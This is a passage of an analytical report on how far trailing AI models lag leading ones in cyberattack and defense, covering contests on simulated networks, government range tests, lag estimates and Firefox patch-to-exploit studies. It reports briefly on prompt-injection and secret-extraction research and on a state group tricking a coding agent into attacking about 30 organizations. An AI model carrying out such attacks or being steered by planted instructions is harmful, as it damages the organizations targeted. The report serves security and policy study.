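| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 27 flags in the same lab | not tested | not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 67 of 164 flags on test networks, 14 of 27 in the lab | won 6 of 6 enterprise runs and 0 of 6 military runs | won 6 of 6 enterprise runs and 0 of 6 military runs |

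A trailing state attacking a hardened project belongs in one of the top two rows of the right-hand column. Those cells are empty in these studies, which tested a strong attacker against an equal or weaker defender. The matches between copies of Sonnet 4 don't fill them either, because the teams were equal.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used only Opus 4.6 as the attacker in defended runs because the other two models could not sustain a long attack across all the networks, even without a defender. alias2-mini captured nothing on the eight test networks. A model that far behind would presumably do no better against a defender.

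Opus 4.5 came out only 2.4 months before Opus 4.6. Its best run in the 15-machine lab captured 8 flags, compared with 14 for Opus 4.6. The real difference may be smaller, because eight of Opus 4.5's ten runs ended early when connections or tools failed. In an easier lab with two machines, it captured all five flags in 77 minutes. An attacker one generation behind was therefore noticeably weaker but could still break into poorly protected networks.

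Some of the empty cells can be filled by inference, assuming that a weaker attacker never does better than a stronger one and a stronger defender never does worse than a weaker one. Opus 4.6 failed against alias2-mini on the military network, and on the test networks when alias2-mini covered every machine, so Opus 4.5 should fail against Opus 4.6 in the same places. A lag could change the winner on the enterprise network, where Opus 4.6 beat an equal defender six times out of six. The contests don't show whether a lag of one generation, or three, would have protected that network.

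That ranking assumption can fail. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) covers a different field, the security of AI agents, where an attacker might try to get an agent to reveal a secret. Three models attacked and defended in every pairing, for a total of 945 contests. Attackers succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the order reversed when the task was to protect a secret from earlier in a session. In a repeat of that scenario, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.

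The best defender overall can be the worst at a particular task, and an attacker needs to find only one such task. This resembles the independent discovery of software flaws.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) pits weaker attackers against a stronger defender, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it tests prompt injection (planting malicious instructions in text that an AI reads), not attacks on networks.

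### How far the results can be trusted

The most obvious weakness of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is that it ran each defended case on the enterprise and military networks only once. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites an experiment that repeated an identical attack 100 times per agent. Success rates ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model, so a single run is weak evidence of what would usually happen.

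The military network held in all six runs with Opus 4.6 defending, but so few runs leave a lot of room for doubt. If the attacker's true chance of success were 39% per run, the network would still hold six times in a row about one time in 20. A state that could make several attempts would accept a much lower chance than 39%.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Alias Robotics makes both alias2-mini and the software that runs the agents, and Cyber Ranges, which supplied the larger networks, also has employees among the co-authors. *Synthetic APTs* declares no competing interests and describes alias2-mini as strategically equivalent to Opus 4.6, although alias2-mini lost twice as many machines. Both papers do, however, report alias2-mini's failures in detail. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to alias2-mini, since it received instructions developed for Opus 4.6.

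The defender's advantages are less of a problem than they look, because real defenders also know their own networks and hold the administrator passwords, and a project that a leader had hardened would have had far more than 30 minutes of preparation. But the contests don't test an attacker that is already inside when the defender starts work. In tests by Sperisen and colleagues, one AI model used progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. A trailing state with an old foothold in a project's network might likewise need a less capable model than a state starting from nothing.

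The attackers also set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they are. A state could have human experts direct the AI and avoid the clumsiest mistakes.

The contests' most important limitation for studying capability lag may be the kind of weakness that decided them. When Opus 4.6 first took over the enterprise network, it relied on passwords that were reused, left in files or never changed from the factory setting, and used no software flaws. The earlier game-theory models concern a race to find unknown flaws, which hardly took place here. A hardened project should have no factory passwords left, so an attacker would need to find software flaws, and a lag might matter more than it did on these networks.

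None of these network contests used a model newer than Opus 4.6. Stronger models might prepare a network more carefully, attack it more patiently, or both.

### Whether models are worse at defending

A lead in AI helps the defender less if models are much better at attacking than at defending. Simbian, a startup that sells automated security monitoring, argues that they are. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) asked five models to find an intruder's traces in computer logs. Each test contained 75,000 to 135,000 records from a simulated attack, and the models received no hints about what to look for.

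The best model, Opus 4.6, identified only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attacker behavior. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

A later release covered 11 models, and all of them failed too. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 46% in one place and 4.49% in another, but these are separate measures. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the model had a coverage score of 0.46 and found 4.49% of the malicious events, at an average cost of $17.98 a run.

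Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, told MSSP Alert that defense is harder because an attacker has a clear target, while a defender has at best partial traces of the attacker. Black Hat MEA adds that an attacker finds out at once when an exploit works, whereas a defender gets no signal that the search is complete. Both points are plausible, but Simbian has a product to sell. SecurityBrief US quotes the company's claim of 95% accuracy in customers' systems once it adds its own software to the models.

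Other tests give much higher scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared newer models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles, and on 31 questions about two past intrusions.

| Model | Attack puzzles solved | Score on intrusion questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% |

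Two of these models did better at defense than at attack. The scores exaggerate the difference, because the test counts a refusal as a failure and GPT-5.6 Terra refused a third of its attempts at the attack puzzles. The defense data have also been public for years, so models may have seen the answers in training. The defense questions also make the task easier, because they indicate what to look for and most include context from earlier stages of the investigation.

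*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports intermediate results for agents that had to reconstruct an intruder's actions from weak leads. On average, 11 models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions discoverable from the logs, but their final reports properly supported only 25%.

The scores seem to fall as guidance decreases, although the tests also use different models and data. A defender of an AI project would often start as in Simbian's test, not knowing whether anything is wrong. But it wouldn't need to find every trace of an intruder, because one good alert may be enough to start a response. In *Synthetic APTs*, where the agents could use ordinary monitoring software, the defender noticed the attacker in 13 of the 20 runs but often still failed to stop it.

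In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, lagged the best model by 8 points at attack and 21 points at defense. Extra spending also helped it more at attack. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the share of attack puzzles it solved from 76.1% to 86.4%, while doubling the limit on the defense questions added less than one point.

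The measured attack gap may be too small, since refusals lowered some leading models' scores and GPT-5.5 had little room left to improve. No one defended the puzzles, either. If the pattern carries over to defended networks, a trailing state could make up part of its lag by paying for more attempts, while the leader would find it harder to improve its monitoring that way.

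## How far behind trailing models are, in months

None of the network contests matched a trailing attacker against a stronger defender, so they don't show how large a realistic lag is. Most of the evidence on the size of the lag comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The best closed models are mostly American and the best open-weight ones mostly Chinese, so the comparison is a rough stand-in for a contest between states.

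### Counting the months

To state a lag in months, researchers look for the date when the frontier, meaning the best model at a given time, first reached the trailing model's score:

lag = D − T

A trailing model's lag is how long before its release a leading model first scored at least as high. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this measure to a general index of AI ability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which a closed model had matched 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long Z.ai would need to reach that score.

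The lag also depends on the date it is measured. It is smallest on the day a trailing model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better trailing model replaces it. Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on August 14, 2026. Mythos Preview, released on April 7, was the first model to reach GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's cyber index, so the lag was 4.2 months at the announcement. By October 23, GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on the index, and the lag had grown to 6.5 months.

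Attackers may also have to wait for a model's weights to be released. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Short tasks and long attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

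AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each task tests a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking into a web application. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

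The lag was longer on cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this range, and AISI's headline figure describes only the best open-weight model.

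AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many short tasks. The steps of a range must also be completed in order, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 can't try step 20, whereas a model that fails one short task can still pass the other 69. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The results don't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

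Ten runs per model is also a small sample. The table shows how many runs completed The Last Ones, which no model before Mythos Preview had completed.

| Model | Complete runs (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported the first results, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the later ones. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and one that succeeds in 6 could have a rate between 26% and 88%. These intervals overlap too much for the runs to establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. But it also completed a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done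 before. On the hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Today.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, shows how much the lag depends on what counts as catching up. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its one complete run came just over three months after Mythos Preview's release, but on average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

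Unlike the contests, these ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Their designers had also planted a route for the attacker. These conditions may make trailing models look more capable than they are, because a cheap model can keep trying after it fails. A run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so 71 V4-Pro runs would cost about as much as one Opus run. An attacker with Kimi K3's one-in-ten success rate would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts, but on a monitored network the first failure might alert the defenders.

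### Epoch AI's cyber index

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates that GLM-5.3 scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which combined about 15 tests when Epoch introduced it. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) score GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview has 165, and by October the leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had 171.

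The estimate of six to seven months counts time up to October. AISI instead counted the time from one model's release to another's. Counted that way, the lag on Epoch's index is 4.2 months, close to AISI's four months on short tasks.

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The uncertainty about a single model can be larger than the lag. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

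The index also mostly measures how well models build exploits for flaws that someone has already found. In June, the best models had nearly maxed out every test Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. In the game-theory models, a hardened project's safety depends on whether its rival can find flaws that the leader missed, which can't be determined from a lag in exploit-building.

### How the choice of tests changes the lag

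Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 suggest no lag on one benchmark, CyberGym, but a lag on another, ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 had the best score of any model on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash a program after reading a description of its flaw. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78, according to Z.ai figures relayed by EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models.

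ExploitBench is probably a better guide than CyberGym. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, which would mean the best models can no longer score well above the rest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, and that measuring models from all periods on a single benchmark set is a mistake.

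Developers can also train toward public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of general ability, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to protect their questions may run open models through outside providers that degrade the models' performance.

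Refusals lowered some leading models' scores on the hacking puzzles, and they can distort the measured lag too. To limit this, CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, test whether a trailing model reaches a capability threshold rather than whether it matches a leading model's score. They report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, and that Mythos Preview became the first model to do so at a sophisticated level about five months before they wrote. Their ExploitBench-style threshold is easier to meet than equal performance. They also work with Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

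Several of the estimates below are for general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figure. The 5.7-month estimate comes from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which summarizes a study by Lyptus Research.

| Source | Date | Method | What it measures | Lag in months |
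|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Internal tests of open-weight models | Cyber skills | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks | Separate cyber skills | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges | Long attacks without a defender | almost 7 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | 2026 | GLM-5 against the closed frontier | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Fasano and colleagues | September 2026 | Time since Mythos Preview's announcement | Building complete exploits | about 5 |
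| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a combined index | Mostly exploit-building | 6–7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Average for the best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a combined index | General ability | 3.4 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier frontier scores | General ability | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Chinese models against American ones | General ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

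In 2026, trailing models seem to be at least as far behind in cyber skills as in general ability, and perhaps a month or two further. Differences in how the lags are counted could explain some of any extra lag.

### From months to capability

One way to convert a lag in months into capability uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the leader's horizon is longer than the trailing state's by a factor of

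2^(lag / doubling time)

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. In November 2026, it reported that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so a model six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours.

METR's tasks are mostly software work. For hacking, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Human experts attempted just over a third of the tasks, and the lengths of the rest are expert guesses. Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024.

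| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months (METR, software) | Every 4.7 months (AISI, cyber) | Every 5.7 months (Lyptus, cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.9 times | 4.3 times |

The cyber figures may be out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed far above AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in AISI's test takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the model's limit.

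Faster progress also makes it harder to say whether trailing models are catching up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. If that was right for 2025, the lag of 6 to 10 months meant that leading models could do tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as trailing models could. In 2026 the lag is shorter, but the ratio is 1.8 to 2.8, so trailing models would be closer in months but no closer in the tasks they can do. If the horizon was already doubling every 4.7 months in 2025, however, the ratio that year was 2.4 to 4.4, and the gap in task length has since shrunk.

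Sudden jumps in capability make a lag in months an unreliable measure of the capability gap. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, a lag of four months. But Mythos Preview was already out, and if it was seven months ahead of trend, its ability was what the trend would have reached in November. Assuming Opus 4.6 was on trend, GLM-5.2 was then about nine months of ordinary progress behind the best model. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Mythos Preview puts that gap at 5 to 15 months.

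Spending more on tokens can raise the horizon as much as a new model does. When Lyptus Research reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals ten months of progress. A trailing state could make up for a typical lag by paying more per attack if the leader didn't also spend more on defense. If both spent more, the leader would probably gain more, since AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger token limits.

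### What the surrounding software adds

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested how far 18 American and Chinese models could get on their own. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no supporting software. The firm's index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled programs and one for progress through an attack on a monitored corporate network.

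| Model | Finding flaws | Progress through the attack | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, software that supplies a model with tools, memory and feedback, and reports that the model rivaled Mythos. If this was Sonnet 5, it had ranked 15th of 18 before it got the harness. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the harness as cheap. A trailing state could presumably build something similar, though Booz Allen had not tested how much a harness would help the Chinese models.

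The result may apply only to the easier part of an attack. Given a stolen password, Mythos took over the network in every attempt, so the network may have been too easy to show how much better Mythos was than Sonnet with a harness. The models differed more in their ability to find flaws. When the target was a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, nine leading models scored zero. Only Anthropic's best models identified the flaw, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. Booz Allen doesn't report that a harness closed this gap, which matters more against a project with no weak passwords left.

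The index's results also differ from those of other tests. The index puts GLM-5.2 a point above Opus 4.8, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks. Refusals may explain some of the difference, since at least one leading model refused part of the attack in Booz Allen's tests.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells technology to US defense and security agencies. It recommends that the government invest in AI for both attack and defense, and it reports that its own countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%. A later edition adds newer models and revises the rankings, so the scores above are current only as of August 2026.

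### Open-weight models and real states

A state may have better models than those anyone can download. It could keep its own models private or require companies to share unreleased ones, and public tests would include neither. Epoch AI's comparison of all Chinese and American models since 2023 comes closer to measuring the gap between states, but it measures general ability and includes only the models Epoch knows about.

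A state can also train an open-weight model further for attack, and the gains could be large. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built both on the same base model and attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. A state with enough computing power and skilled researchers might make similar gains without training a model from scratch. AISI's results don't account for this, because AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance.

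Human experts could help with even less effort. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched a stronger model for 11 steps and then stalled. If a state hacker could get it past the next step, it might be able to continue, and the state would then be less far behind than its model.

Some attacks also need less skill than these tests demand. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, for example, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 published fixes to work from.

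A trailing state can sometimes use the leader's model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. For that operation, the lag behind Anthropic's public models was zero. But such access is unreliable. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide at short notice.

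Other factors, such as the leader's unreleased and restricted models, make the real lag longer than the measured one. Anthropic initially gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, and a newer version completed twice as many runs of The Last Ones. Such a lead is hard to forecast. Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but GPT-5.5 came close on AISI's tests within weeks.

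Developers may also deliberately make their open-weight models worse at hacking. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and, according to Raschka, released its weights on November 4. The company said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Raschka's 93-day lag for the model is therefore probably too short for hacking. The protection is limited, since the model still scored far above the previous version's 33%, and a state could try to restore the missing skills with its own training data.

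## What happened when trailing models met patched software

In April 2026, Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Open-weight models with similar skills arrived in late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues describe the months in between as a head start for defenders. This is close to a natural experiment on capability lag, because defenders used a leading model to harden widely used software before a trailing model attacked some of it.

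### Hardening Firefox

The best-documented case is the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the source code, so researchers can test both defense and attack on it. Early in 2026, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox source files with Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said the scan found 22 security flaws, according to a news report titled *Mozilla*. Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

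That is about 12 times as many, but the two searches were not a controlled comparison. They covered different versions of the browser, and the second may have used far more computing power. Opus 4.6 also searched first, so Mozilla had presumably fixed the 22 flaws it found by the time Mythos Preview began.

In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla says it saw none among the 271 that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was finding so many so fast. This is encouraging for a leader. If people could have found these flaws, a trailing model probably could have too, and Mozilla patched them first.

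InfoQ (2026) reports that some of the AI's finds in the earlier search matched the results of fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs, but others were kinds of logic error that years of fuzzing had never caught. The AI found them within weeks. A rival's model, trained differently, might also find flaws in software that the leader considers clean.

### From a published fix to an exploit

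Once Mozilla publishes a fix, attackers can study it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could use such fixes to build exploits. For each of 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave each model the changed code and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model had to trigger the flaw, then build an exploit that worked only on the old copy. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private.

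| Result | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered in at least one of three attempts (of 18) | – | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws triggered in all 50 attempts (of 18) | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | – | 15 | 18 |
| Full Windows exploits | – | 0 | 8 |

Models differ much more in building finished exploits than in triggering flaws. Opus 4.8 triggered nearly as many Firefox flaws as Mythos Preview but built only a quarter as many exploits. On Windows, it came close to an exploit several times but never completed one. Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, built one Firefox exploit, while Mythos Preview built eight. Opus 4.5, released 2.4 months before Opus 4.6, triggered two flaws and exploited neither.

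The trailing models were also much less consistent. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were that reliable on only one. But unreliability matters less here than on a monitored network, because an attacker can practice on its own copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures.

An attacker does not need an exploit for every fix. Opus 4.6's one exploit out of 18 might have been enough to start a break-in, although a real attack would have needed further steps because Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's protections.

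Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship these fixes to users after publishing them. A model that took a hundred times as long to build its first exploit would still have finished it in about four days. At this stage, a capability lag therefore gives little protection unless it leaves the attacker unable to build the exploit at all.

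### Six Firefox releases

By the autumn, an open-weight model could turn patches into exploits. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the model got one instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then worked without help. Unlike the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, which were given the relevant code changes, it also had to recognize which changes were security fixes, because Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements.

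GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues had first spent over $100,000 building a realistic test environment and doing preliminary runs, so the $1,000 applies to an attacker who already has a working setup. Success meant reading a file on the computer of anyone who opened a particular webpage. That would be at most a first step for an attacker trying to delay an AI project.

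The lag of six to seven months that Barry estimated for GLM-5.3 is far longer than the few weeks that a Firefox fix usually takes to ship. Under nested discovery that should have been enough, but a published fix saves the attacker the search. After publication, the attacker's only remaining delay is the time it needs to build the exploit, and its window is

time until the fix ships + time to install it − time to build the exploit

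Suppose building the exploit takes two days. The attacker then has 17 days before any user can get the fix if it ships after 19 days, or five days if it ships after a week. The effective lag here is therefore two days at most, which is shorter than the remediation time even at a company that updates its browser every week, as Mozilla and Google now do.

Mozilla would have to ship each fix and get it installed within 12 hours, the time the fastest attack took, to close the window by speed alone. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers could also keep fixes private until release, which would remove the part of the window before the fix ships.

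However, the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a separate, unpublished flaw as well as on published fixes. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, after Ament and colleagues reported it. The fix should make later attacks of the same kind harder.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, even though Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on them. They warn that the attacks might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. Still, the failure suggests that a model can know about a flaw in a browser but be unable to get past the browser's other defenses. In that case, a capability lag does help the defender.

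### Thousands of reports and few repairs

Mozilla has its own security staff and controls its own code. Much of the open-source software that Mythos Preview searched depends on a few volunteers, and repairs there have been far slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in such software through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports counts that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck made from the ledger's November 2 version.

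| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

A further 30,000 or so candidate flaws had not reached the ledger at all.

The figure of 217 makes repairs look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. The dashboard's count rose by 208 between September and November, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) gives in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead emphasizes that only 15 more flaws were marked fixed in those two months. VulnCheck sells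 data on software flaws, which may partly explain its harsh tone. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

Even so, 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported seven months after Glasswing began. The share should rise, because many of the reports are recent; the ledger more than doubled after early September. But users still have to install the fixes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), organizations often have to test a fix first to avoid crashes, and many fixes require downtime.

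Most of the delay comes earlier, while people check what the model has found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, so maintainers can't tell from Claude's ratings what to fix first.

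Companies that own their code did better. Anthropic reports that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Some software was therefore protected within weeks while other software was still exposed when GLM-5.3 arrived, even though the model and its lead over rivals were the same. In these cases, the time taken to fix flaws seems to have mattered more than the size of the lead.

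### Do weaker models find what stronger ones missed?

Faster repairs can't help with flaws that the leading model never finds. A trailing model is likely to find more of these flaws if the two models' discoveries are close to independent than if they are close to nested, with the leader finding almost everything the trailing model does.

The unpublished flaw used in the Firefox attacks may be the most direct evidence so far that trailing models can still find flaws in patched software. GLM-5.3, a trailing model, found it at least five months after Mozilla had used a stronger model to fix 271 flaws. Linux.org.ru, a Russian technology site, reports that GLM-5.3 found the flaw from scratch in each attack, so it can't have been very hard for the model to find.

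The flaw may still have been there because Mythos Preview missed it, which would be a clear case of a weaker model finding what a stronger one did not. Or Mozilla may have known about it and not yet fixed it, in which case the problem was how long the fix took. It may also have entered the code after the spring search. Mozilla's internal records could probably show which explanation is right. Without them, the case shows only that a trailing model can still find a flaw in software that a leading model has already searched.

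Epoch AI's review of the public evidence concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but it found no clear sign of a similar advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

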